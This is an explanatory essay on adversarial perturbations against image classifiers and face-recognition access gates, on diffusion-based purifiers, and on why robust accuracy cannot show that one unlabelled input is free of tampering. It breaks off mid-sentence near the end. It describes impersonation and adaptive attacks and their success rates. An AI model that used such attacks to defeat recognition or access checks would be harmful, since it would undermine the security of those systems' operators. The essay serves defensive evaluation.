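# Why classification accuracy does not show that an input is free of adversarial perturbation, and what can be checked when the true label is unknown

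## Adversarial inputs, purifiers and recognition systems in use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a recognition system gives a wrong answer. Usually the input is a photograph, and the attacker adds a faint pattern to its pixels. A person still sees the same cat or face, but the classifier, the program that assigns a label to the image, outputs a different label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early attacks of this kind to work published in 1988. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could fool spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective method of making them against neural networks.

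Some defences retrain the classifier on attacked images. Others leave it unchanged and either clean or reject each input just before recognition. Researchers mostly judge defences that clean inputs by the classifier's accuracy on labelled test images after cleaning. A system in use receives images one at a time without labels, which raises the question of what that accuracy shows about any single image.

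### Perturbations and budgets

Write x for the clean image, as a long list of pixel values, and x' for the attacked one. Then

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the evaluator assumes the attacker will make. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, state the other half of the definition: the classifier's top label for x' must differ from the true label. A tampered image can meet the first condition and still be classified correctly, in which case it is not an adversarial example under this definition.

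The bars around δ stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and readers need to know which norm is used to interpret a value of ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every channel of every pixel up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136.

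The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a change of 8/255 in all of them has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Common ℓ2 budgets there are 0.5 and 1. They allow less change in total, but the attacker may concentrate it in a few pixels. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change, regardless of the size of each change.

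Adversarial perturbations can be visible, although those within 8/255 are hard to see. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that pick a product from an image of a web page. They also tested perturbations of up to 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range, which are plainly visible. Two annotators classified the attacked product photos at least as accurately as the clean ones. The perturbations had therefore not changed the true labels, and a wrong choice by the agent still counted as an error.

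Real attackers do not limit their changes to a perturbation budget ε. NIST's real-world cases include the face-recognition service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and the suspect in a later fraud case used wigs. No value of ε can describe a disguise such as a wig, but a budget makes the claim that a defence works precise enough to test.

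### What the attacker knows

Any test also assumes how much the attacker knows. An attacker may know the classifier but not any defence in front of it; Lin and colleagues call this attacker grey-box. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the perturbation to get through it. A black-box attacker knows neither, and can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on another model and hope it carries over. Attacks that rely on queries are still practical, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

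The term "white-box" is also common and describes an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Readers may not know whether "the system" includes the defence, so "adaptive" is safer.

Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on agents in which attacks against one vision-language model succeeded 93.3% of the time. Ordinary JPEG compression of the image cut the success rate to 21.6%, but it rose to 53.3% when the attackers took the same compression into account.

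### Purifiers and detectors

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) survey defenses across the whole life cycle of a model in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They note that once a system is running, the defender controls only the input and can either correct it or reject it.

A purifier transforms every input before recognition to remove or weaken any perturbation, and the classifier then labels the result. Clean inputs go through it too, because nobody knows in advance which ones carry an attack, so every image loses some detail. A detector flags suspect inputs so that the system can decline to label them. It leaves most images unchanged but rejects some clean ones.

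Someone also has to handle the inputs that a system refuses to classify. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified only 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

Purifiers can be as simple as JPEG compression or blurring. In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose a filter that picks windows of 3 × 3 pixels at random and overwrites each with its average. They reason that most changes in this type of attack are at the limit of the budget, +ε or −ε, so neighbouring changes tend to cancel when averaged. Averaging also removes fine detail from the face, so they add a second stage that restores the picture with a generative model, a network that has learned from many clean images what such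 images look like.

### Diffusion purification, step by step

Most recent purifiers rely on one type of generative model, the diffusion model. Training teaches it to undo noise. Starting from pure random noise, it can produce a new image by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence in 2022 under the name DiffPure, and later methods mostly vary their recipe:

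1. Bring the input to the resolution of the diffusion model, by resizing it or by cutting it into tiles.
2. Add random noise, up to a chosen noise level t* between 0 and 1.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. At each small step the network estimates in which direction the image becomes more probable and moves it that way, with a little fresh randomness.
4. Pass the result to the unchanged classifier.

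The second step has a short formula:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x' + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and α(t*) falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. So the attacked image fades while the noise rises. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation, which is faint and local, and leaves the broad shapes from which the model can redraw the rest. Nie and colleagues prove that the distribution of noised clean images and the distribution of noised attacked images never move apart as t increases. That is a theorem about populations of images, and nothing in it guarantees the outcome for one particular picture.

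The chosen t* must add enough noise to remove the perturbation without destroying so much of the content that the model generates a plausible image of something else. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. They chose a t* of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 against a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 0.4 to 0.5 for portraits against a budget of 16/255.

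They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original. With high probability, and provided that the network's estimates stay within a fixed size,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ grows with t* and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term on the right is the size of the perturbation, which is exactly how far the attacked image was from the original before anyone purified it. The other terms only add to it. The bound therefore limits the damage that purification can do, and does not prove that the purified image is any closer to the original than the attacked one was. The case that the perturbation goes away rests on experiments.

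Randomness and image resolution both affect the later results. The same image, purified twice, comes out slightly different and may get different answers. Systems therefore often purify several copies and combine the answers, and the rule for combining them changes the result. Lin and colleagues tested a purifier on questions about text in photographs. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.8 percentage points when they averaged the scores of four runs, and by 4.0 points when they took a vote over twenty runs. Shrinking the photographs to 256 × 256 pixels first, as existing purifiers do, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points because small print becomes illegible.

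Purification also takes time. Nie and colleagues call their own purifier, DiffPure, too slow for real-time tasks. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one run of a 200-step purifier took about 64 seconds per photograph, and a version with four network evaluations took 1.4 seconds. Huang and colleagues report about 0.2 seconds per image for theirs. The images and set-ups differ, so these times are comparable only by order of magnitude, but a minute is too long to wait at a door, where a fraction of a second would be acceptable.

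### Clean and robust accuracy

Papers on purifiers report two main figures. Let x₁ to xₙ be test images with true labels y₁ to yₙ, P the purifier, and C the classifier. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[C(P(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[C(P(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = yᵢ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the defended system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack, where δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack found for image i. Every term in both sums depends on the true label yᵢ and cannot be computed without it.

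Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ widely. Huang and colleagues list an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.36% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.50% clean and 42.20% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and 93.11% and 62.13% for the best version of its own purifier. The original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of about 71% at the same budget under a different attack, so a robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it.

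Attacking a diffusion purifier takes so much computing that Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images, and later papers such as *NADD* (2026) used the same number. With 512 images, chance can move a result near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction.

### A gate that recognises faces

Consider a door that opens for staff when a camera recognises them. At enrolment, the operator photographs each employee, and a network turns the photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, 512 of them in the systems that Wang and colleagues tested. The gate stores this list as the employee's template. Later somebody walks up and claims to be that employee. The camera takes a picture, the same network turns it into a second list, and the gate computes the cosine similarity of the two,

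s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is higher the more nearly the lists point in the same direction. If s reaches a threshold τ, the door opens.

Such a gate's false-reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that score below τ, and its false-accept rate is the share of impostors' attempts that score τ or higher. The operator can lower one rate by moving τ, but this raises the other.

An impersonation attack tries to cause a false accept. The attacker perturbs an impostor's picture until its similarity to an employee's template passes the threshold τ. The correct output is then a refusal, which doesn't require identifying the impostor. Wang and colleagues ran such attacks with 500 attacked images of 50 people, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). They set the undefended gate's threshold where both error rates on unattacked pictures were equal, at 0.28%, and the gate accepted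 every attacked picture.

They then put DiffPure between the camera and the network. False accepts under five standard attacks on the face model fell to between 0% and 32.8%, depending on the attack. False rejects of genuine users rose from 0.28% to 5%, though part of that increase may come from a stricter threshold, which they raised from 0.61 to 0.71. When the attacker adapted to the purifier, 99.4% of attacks succeeded. Their own combination of filter and diffusion model reduced that to 77.4%, which is still far too high for real access control.

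Wang and colleagues could compute all of these rates because they knew who was in each picture. A deployed model works on what NIST calls "new, unlabeled data samples". Suppose that the gate has just purified a picture and the score is 0.74 against a threshold of 0.71. The picture could show the employee, or an impostor whose perturbation survived the purifier. The operator has the picture, the purified copy, the template, the score and a claimed name, but nobody at the gate can confirm that the name is correct.

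## Four things "adversarial-free" can mean

When a vendor tells the operator of such a gate that its purified pictures are "adversarial-free", the vendor could mean that nobody tampered with them, that the purifier has undone the tampering, that the tampering no longer affects the gate's decision, or that the decision is right. An input can have one of these properties and lack the others.

Let x be the clean original, x' the input that arrives, and c the function that gives a picture's true label. The whole system's answer is F(x') = C(P(x')), where P is the purifier and C is the classifier. If there is no purifier, P leaves the input unchanged.

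### The definitions

An input is *unaltered* if nobody has perturbed it:

x' = x

Whether someone has perturbed an input is a fact about its history, which the pixels don't reveal, because the same pixels could come straight from a camera or from altering a different picture. Checking it takes the original file or a trusted record of it, such as a digital signature made inside the camera. But a signature can only show whether the image changed after capture. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists eyeglasses, T-shirts and make-up among the physical objects that researchers have used to fool recognition systems, and a photograph of someone wearing such glasses can carry a valid signature. The paper also notes a broader use of "adversarial example" for any input that produces a wrong answer, with no original to compare it to. The next two properties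 have no meaning under that usage.

A purified input is *restored* if it matches the clean original within a stated tolerance ρ:

D(P(x'), x) ≤ ρ

Here D is some measure of distance, and the tolerance ρ has to be smaller than the perturbation. If D is the ℓ∞ norm and ρ is 8/255, every image attacked at that budget counts as restored before anyone has purified it. The choice of D also matters. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of purification as making D as small as possible, but it measures pixel fidelity, structural similarity and facial identity separately, and a portrait can do well on one and badly on another. Checking any of them requires the clean original.

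An input is *harmless* if the system gives the answer it would give on the clean original:

F(x') = F(x)

Whether an input is adversarial-free in this sense depends on the particular system, so replacing the classifier or the purifier can change the verdict. For example, some speech samples fool a speaker verifier that has a defense but not the same verifier without it. Anyone with the original input and access to the system can check this without a label, because it doesn't matter whether the prediction is correct. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that when an attack is defined as any change of prediction, the prediction may be wrong before the change and right after it.

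An answer is *correct* if it equals the true label:

F(x') = c(x')

To check this, someone has to know the label, but they don't need the original picture.

### Which true label counts

The formula for robust accuracy compares the system's answer with c(x), the label of the clean test image, because that is the label the benchmark supplies. The definition of "correct" above uses c(x'), the label of the picture as it now is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature used three definitions of a successful attack, which differ only in what they compare the new answer with. In the notation used here, they are:

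- prediction change: F(x') ≠ F(x)
- corrupted instance: F(x') ≠ c(x)
- error region: F(x') ≠ c(x')

An input is "harmless" if it avoids the prediction-change condition and "correct" if it avoids the error-region condition. Robust accuracy counts the inputs that avoid the corrupted-instance condition. Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions under which the three conditions are equivalent. The first is that the system labelled the original input correctly, F(x) = c(x). The second, which they call "truth proximity", is that a small perturbation never changes the true label, so c(x') = c(x).

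The definitions can disagree even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose that the inputs are strings of bits, that the true label is 1 only when five particular bits are all 1, and that the classifier computes this rule. Flipping one of those bits in an input where all five are 1 changes the classifier's answer from 1 to 0. The new input is adversarial under the prediction-change definition, but not under the error-region definition, because 0 is now the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed rules of this kind, found that the definitions sometimes led to very different bounds, and recommended the error-region one. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition and notes that the error-region one typically can't be measured, since people usually have no labels for perturbed points.

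So truth proximity matters a lot. It held for Lin and colleagues' product photos, even at 64/255. It fails for what *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls invariance-based adversarial examples, where the true class changes but the classifier's output stays the same.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such inputs from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They altered some images with an algorithm and others by hand, trying to change the digit a person would read, then asked 40 people to label the altered images mixed with unaltered ones. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images altered by the algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand.

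They then tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change within that budget could move it off the correct test label. On 100 automatic pictures, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was sound and the automatic changes rarely moved the classifier off the original label, but more than a third of its answers on those pictures were wrong according to the labellers.

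Defences can make this worse. An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 51% of the automatic pictures that had changed it at 0.4, while a defended network called Binary-ABS agreed on 8%. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported no known approach that improved robustness to these inputs without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks.

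The same thing happens at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, although 0.4 (102/255) is almost thirteen times as large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, which got 2,629 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those images and classed 727 as "invalid" because too few labellers could recognise the original object. For 39% of the invalid images, roughly 280, most of the human labellers chose the same supposedly wrong label as the classifier. Excluding the invalid images raised robust accuracy to 79.49%. Three human labellers from the research team are too few to establish the exact share, but the result shows that the standard budget allows such images.

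Choosing a better norm would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that is always consistent with the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Face recognition at a gate is simpler in one respect, because the true label is the person who stood there. Changing the pixels cannot change who that was, although it may well change who a guard thinks is in the picture.

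### The hard cases

A purified face can look like an ordinary photograph and still show a different person. Much of the evidence comes from the related field of face restoration, where generative models turn blurred or damaged portraits into sharp ones. Like purifiers, these models have to fill in detail missing from the input. *HonestFace* (2025) lists natural appearance and fidelity to the person's identity as two separate aims. In the comparisons in *FaceMe* (2025), some earlier methods produced high-quality pictures that did not preserve the person's identity. In an experiment in *Overcoming False Illusions in Real-World Face Restoration with Multi-Modal Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), pictures made without the component that supplies identity information kept their quality but showed a false identity.

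A perturbation can also persist after its visible traces are gone. *AEGIS* (2025) describes perturbations that stop face recognisers from matching a person's 3D avatar. After a restoration model removed the visible artefacts, the recogniser still matched none of the faces.

Some people perturb their own portraits so that image generators produce poor results from them. Sun and colleagues write the owner's task as

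maximise D(M(x), M(x + η)), with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

where M is the generator and η the protective perturbation. Mathematically this is an attack, but the roles have switched. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) the owner of the picture is the defender and the party who purifies it is the attacker. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes purification as exposing such images to forgery again. A detector that flags one of these portraits is right about its history, and would be wrong to conclude that its sender means harm.

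Ordinary processing, such as compression and resizing, can make a perturbation much less effective without restoring the original image. Sun and colleagues compressed protected portraits as JPEGs and then halved their width and height, which removed three quarters of the pixels. For one protection method, the structural similarity between edits of the protected portraits and edits of the clean ones rose from 0.51 to 0.88, where 1 means identical.

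The table applies the four definitions to these cases. "Restored" applies only where a purifier has run.

| Case | Unaltered | Restored | Harmless | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image, still labelled correctly | No | No purifier | Yes, if the system also had the original right | Yes |
| Untouched image, labelled wrongly | Yes | No purifier | Yes | No |
| A 3 altered until people read 5; the system still answers 3 | No | No purifier | Yes | No |
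| Image altered until people and the system both see a new class | No | No purifier | No, if the system had the original right | Yes by what people see, no by the test label |
| Attacked face, purified into a natural-looking picture of someone else | No | No | Yes if the gate still refuses an impostor, no if it now refuses an employee | The same |
| Portrait perturbed by its owner against image generators | No | No purifier | No for the generator; a face recogniser needs its own test | Yes if a recogniser still names the owner |

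Only a few implications hold between the properties. An unaltered input to a deterministic system without a purifier is harmless by definition, since x' and x are the same image. The classifier may still mislabel it. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.36% clean accuracy mislabels about 36 in every thousand unaltered images. With a random purifier, even an unaltered image is harmless only with some probability. A purifier can also cause the classifier to mislabel an image that it would have got right without the purifier, which *NADD* calls purification error.

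Exact restoration makes an input harmless if the purifier also leaves clean images unchanged. Approximate restoration ensures this only if the classifier is known to assign the same label to every image within ρ of the original, because otherwise the remaining difference could change the label.

A harmless input gets a correct answer if both of Diochnos and colleagues' assumptions hold. But the image can't be inferred from the answer. A classifier with ten classes sorts every possible image into ten groups, so a correct answer shows only that the purified image is somewhere in the right group.

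### Why exact restoration is underdetermined

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, start with the goal of making the purified image as close as possible to the clean one, but drop it because different clean images can share the same adversarial counterpart.

With a budget of 8 steps, a pixel value of 128 could have started as any of 17 values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if none of them is near the ends of the scale, the image has 17³⁰⁷² possible originals, a number with 3,780 digits.

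Nearly all of these are speckled variants that no camera would produce, and a generative model can discount them. The difficulty lies with originals that are both plausible. Suppose that two clean photographs, x₁ and x₂, differ by 16 steps at some pixel and by no more than that anywhere. They might be two frames of the same employee taken a moment apart. The picture halfway between them,

x' = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

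lies within 8 steps of both, so an attacker could reach it from either one. The purifier receives only x', and whatever it produces has to serve for both originals. No picture is closer than 8 steps to both. With any tolerance smaller than the budget, then, a single output cannot count as restored in both cases.

This hardly matters for two frames of one employee, since the identity is the same. It matters more for the CIFAR-10 images that fooled people as well as the classifier. A picture that looks like a deer could be an untouched photograph of a deer or an altered photograph of a cat, so even the original label cannot be determined from the pixels alone.

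*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) cites proofs that under certain conditions purification restores the clean sample with high probability. This is consistent with the argument above because any such conditions must make ambiguous pairs rare. Photographs may not meet these conditions, and the failures in *HDRFace* (2026) suggest that some faces do not. When a degraded portrait had lost the cues that identify the person, the exact original remained ambiguous even for a strong generative model, which changed the shape of the eyes and added earrings that the original lacked. Those portraits had lost far more detail than a perturbation of 8/255 removes, but a purifier that adds heavy noise also discards detail.

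### Is it enough to keep the label?

If the original is out of reach, a purifier could aim for less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, call exact return to the clean image "almost impossible and not necessary". For classification, they argue, it is sufficient that the purified image keeps the label. Their objective is to choose the purifier r that maximises

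p̂(y_true | r(x'))

the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label after purification. Nie and colleagues had a similar aim for DiffPure.

There is a good case for this, because a classifier ignores most of what is in a picture, and recovering the exact texture of a cat's fur does not help it classify the image. Zhang and colleagues also point out that by limiting how far the result can move from the input, some purifiers may keep the image inside the region where the attack works. Their method uses the classifier's confidence to steer purification away from the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10 it reached robust accuracies of 73.05% under an ℓ∞ attack and 83.13% under an ℓ2 attack.

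However, the weaker aim is no easier to check on a single input. Zhang and colleagues say that the true label and the clean image are generally unknown in practice, and Shi and colleagues add that the defender does not know the attacker's budget either. Zhang and colleagues use the classifier's top label on the purified image in place of the true label. Their guidance then raises the classifier's confidence in whichever label currently ranks first. This protects a correct label from being lost during purification, but it can strengthen the error if the attack has made a wrong label rank first.

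Their argument is also limited to classification. The operator of a face recognition gate can enrol new people at any time, so there is no fixed set of labels for purification to preserve. *FaceGuard* (2020) therefore sets a stricter aim, requiring that the purified face still match its own subject and that the purifier change the picture only a little. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses a looser test. Its attacks make a face match a chosen target person, and the defence succeeds if the purified face's match score with that target is below the threshold. With one recogniser, 86.8% of purified faces passed this test, compared with none of the undefended ones.

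A purified face that resembles nobody would pass that test. This is acceptable for access control, where the system only has to refuse impostors, but a system searching for a missing person would fail to find them.

Other uses depend on the picture itself. If an operator enrols an employee from a purified photograph, the purifier's changes can affect every later comparison. If a second model reads the text on a badge, the purifier has to preserve the small print as well as the face. In *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) therefore also aim to minimise the difference from the clean original, and warn that a purified image may contain more noise than the attacked one.

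Preserving the label is enough when one classifier with a fixed set of classes uses the picture and the system then discards it. An operator who stores pictures in case of a dispute should also keep each picture as it arrived, because a face that a generative model has partly redrawn is poor evidence of who stood at the door, even if the gate's decision was correct.

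## Why accuracy does not show that a perturbation has been removed

A vendor who calls purified pictures adversarial-free will usually offer robust accuracy as the evidence. The classifier is right about most attacked images after purification, the reasoning goes, so the purifier must be removing the perturbations, so this picture is clean. The case against that inference has three premises:

- Accuracy describes a set of test images and not any single input.
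- A classifier can answer correctly while part of the perturbation is still in the picture.
- A robust accuracy figure holds for the attack that produced it, and a different attack can produce a much lower one.

### An average over a test set

Suppose that a purifier reaches a robust accuracy of 70%, and that the classifier labels restored images correctly 93% of the time, which is about the clean accuracy that Dou and colleagues report for their best purifier on CIFAR-10. What share of the attacked images did the purifier restore? Let r be that share and b the classifier's accuracy on the images that the purifier failed to restore. Then

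0.70 = 0.93 · r + b · (1 − r)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many answers fit:

| Accuracy on unrestored images (b) | Restored share (r) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 0% |

If the classifier gets every unrestored image wrong, the purifier must have restored 0.70 / 0.93 of the images, or about 75%. But it's also possible that the purifier restored nothing and the classifier still classified 70% of the images correctly. Robust accuracy therefore sets an upper limit on the restored share but no lower limit above zero. Even with a robust accuracy of 90%, the restored share could be anything from 0 to 97%. To narrow the range, an evaluator has to compare each purified image with its clean original, which is possible on a benchmark but is a different measurement from accuracy.

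If the next attacked picture resembles the test images and the attacker uses the tested attack, the average accuracy of 70% is a fair estimate of the chance that the system labels that picture correctly. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a treatment works for 70% of patients can reasonably tell the next patient that it has a 70% chance of working. But the chance that the purifier restored the picture could still be anything from 0 to 75%.

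The estimate is also reliable only if the next picture resembles the test set, and evaluators choose their test sets differently. Liu and colleagues kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly before any attack, so its accuracy on unattacked images is 100% without the purifier. After purification, one of their classifiers labelled 87.30% of the unattacked images correctly, which means the purifier caused errors on more than 12% of them. These figures are not directly comparable with accuracies on a full test set, where the classifier also makes errors without the purifier.

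Images within one test set differ too. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually turned a perturbation of constant length from a random direction towards the direction of an actual attack. For most images, the undefended classifier stayed correct until the perturbation pointed close enough to the attack, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. A small group of images lay so near the boundary between two classes that random noise of the same length caused errors. Average accuracy therefore underestimates robustness for some images and overestimates it for others, and the operator of a gate doesn't know which kind a new image is.

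### Correct answers with the perturbation still there

Liu and colleagues use a very simple classifier to work out what happens when a purifier removes most of a perturbation and leaves the rest. The classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · x

An attacker who knows the weights moves every value by ε in whichever direction pushes the output the right way for him. If m is the average size of a weight, the output shifts by

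Δf = ε · m · n

The change to each pixel is tiny, but n is large, so the total shift is not small. If the purifier shrinks every change to a fraction s of its size, the shift becomes s · ε · m · n. The expected shift is the same if the purifier instead removes the perturbation from part of the picture and leaves a share s of the area untouched. So if the attacker used 16 steps and 1 is left, the perturbation keeps a sixteenth of its strength. Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers need to remove perturbations completely.

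The same model shows that accuracy can be high even when a purifier removes only part of the perturbation. Their assumption is that weights and pixel values follow the standard normal distribution. If n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and the classifier answers "yes" whenever f(x) is above zero, outputs on clean inputs have a typical size of about 55. The full perturbation shifts the output by about 77 and changes the answer for roughly 83% of inputs. With an eighth of the perturbation left, the shift is just under 10 and the answer changes for roughly 14%. A purifier that left that eighth in every input would therefore score a robust accuracy of about 86% if all the clean answers were right.

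That calculation used a linear toy model, but real networks are not linear. Liu and Wei tested diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, purified them with three versions of the diffusion process, and compared the results with the clean originals. The last column gives the structural similarity to the original.

| Version of the purifier | ℓ2 distance, before → after | Largest change to one value, before → after | Structural similarity, before → after |
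|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random steps throughout (DDPM) | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse steps only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| Non-random reverse steps (DDIM) | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Purification moved the images away from the originals by all three measures. The standard version increased the largest change to a single value from 8 steps out of 255 to about 81. Liu and Wei found the same pattern with other attacks, on the larger ImageNet benchmark, and with random noise in place of an attack.

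These are averages, so a few images may have ended up closer to their originals, but the typical purified image in this experiment was not restored under any tolerance smaller than the perturbation. The classifier still labelled 71.9% of the images correctly under an ordinary attack on the standard version, close to the 70% in the worked example. The restored share was probably near the bottom of its range.

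Liu and Wei found that purification made the images, as a group, more like clean photographs. It reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. Across purifiers and noise levels, however, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

A diffusion purifier redraws every picture, including clean ones, so the extra distance in these measurements may come entirely from the redrawing and not from the perturbation. Liu and Wei checked this by fixing the purifier's random numbers, so that every copy of an image went through the same noise. The purified copies then clustered tightly around the purified version of the clean image, and the radius of the cluster shrank from 1.004 to 0.241. Measured this way, the purifier removes about three quarters of a small random perturbation, which is the best evidence that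 purifiers do part of their intended job.

About a quarter of the perturbation remains, though, and it would be very hard to find. When Liu and Wei let the purifier's random numbers vary, purified copies of one image scattered with a radius of 3.28. This randomness contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the perturbations did. Even someone comparing the original image with the purified one would see a large difference, nearly all of it made by the purifier and only a small part left from the perturbation.

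The amount of perturbation left does affect the classifier. The next table shows results for the standard version at different numbers of noise steps, with the random numbers fixed during both the attack and the test.

| Noise steps | Share of a random perturbation's length left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

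In the last row, a fifth of the perturbation's length remains on average, and the classifier still gets more than a third of the attacked images right. So correct answers and leftover perturbations occur together in a real purifier as well as in the toy model. However, Liu and Wei measured the remaining share using random noise, and a deliberate perturbation may shrink by a different amount. Their theoretical analysis suggests that purification mostly removes changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely keeps those that resemble the differences between natural images.

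A second group, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, reached a similar view in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) by mapping how a defended system responds to small changes at each place in an image. Under purifiers, many places showed a smooth response in one stable direction, which they interpret as a sign that the purifier has weakened or redirected the perturbation. Fewer places showed the response they associate with full purification, and they conclude that purifiers rarely return an image to its clean state. This conclusion rests on a reading of one figure, so it is weaker evidence than the measured distances.

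Experiments with compression support the same conclusion. *Keep It Real* (2025), by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, tested purifiers that compress each image with a neural network and then rebuild it. Some of these networks have a setting for realism, meaning how natural the rebuilt image looks. At high realism, the network generates plausible detail, such as leaf-like texture where compression has discarded the actual leaves. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, raising the realism of one such purifier increased robust accuracy from 12.20% to 21.10%, and raising another's increased it from 8.60% to 21.18%. Räber and colleagues suggest that the generated detail helps to obscure the perturbation. Accuracy rose because the purifier generated more convincing detail, which need not match the original image.

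A correct answer shows only that any leftover perturbation was too weak to mislead this classifier on this run. The perturbation does not matter for that answer, but it can still cause an error on another run of a random purifier, or after the operator replaces the classifier.

### How DiffPure's figure changed

Robust accuracy counts the perturbations that one attack happened to find. For a purifier without randomness, the accuracy under the best possible attack is

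(1/n) · Σ min 1[C(P(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = yᵢ], taking the minimum over every δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and this can never be higher than the accuracy under any particular attack within the budget. Every published figure is therefore an upper limit, and a better attack can only lower it.

DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is the best-documented case. All figures in this paragraph and the next table are accuracies under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Nie and colleagues first reported 70.64%. Testing a diffusion purifier is difficult because an attack needs the gradient, i.e. how the final answer changes with each pixel, and computing it through all the purifier's steps takes more memory than most machines have. Nie and colleagues therefore used a numerical method that saves memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared that method with a direct calculation through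 a shortened copy of the purifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the memory-saving gradient and 46.84% when the same attack used the direct gradient.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient through all the steps of the purifier, without shortening it. They list their result beside earlier methods, including one that Chen and colleagues published in 2023:

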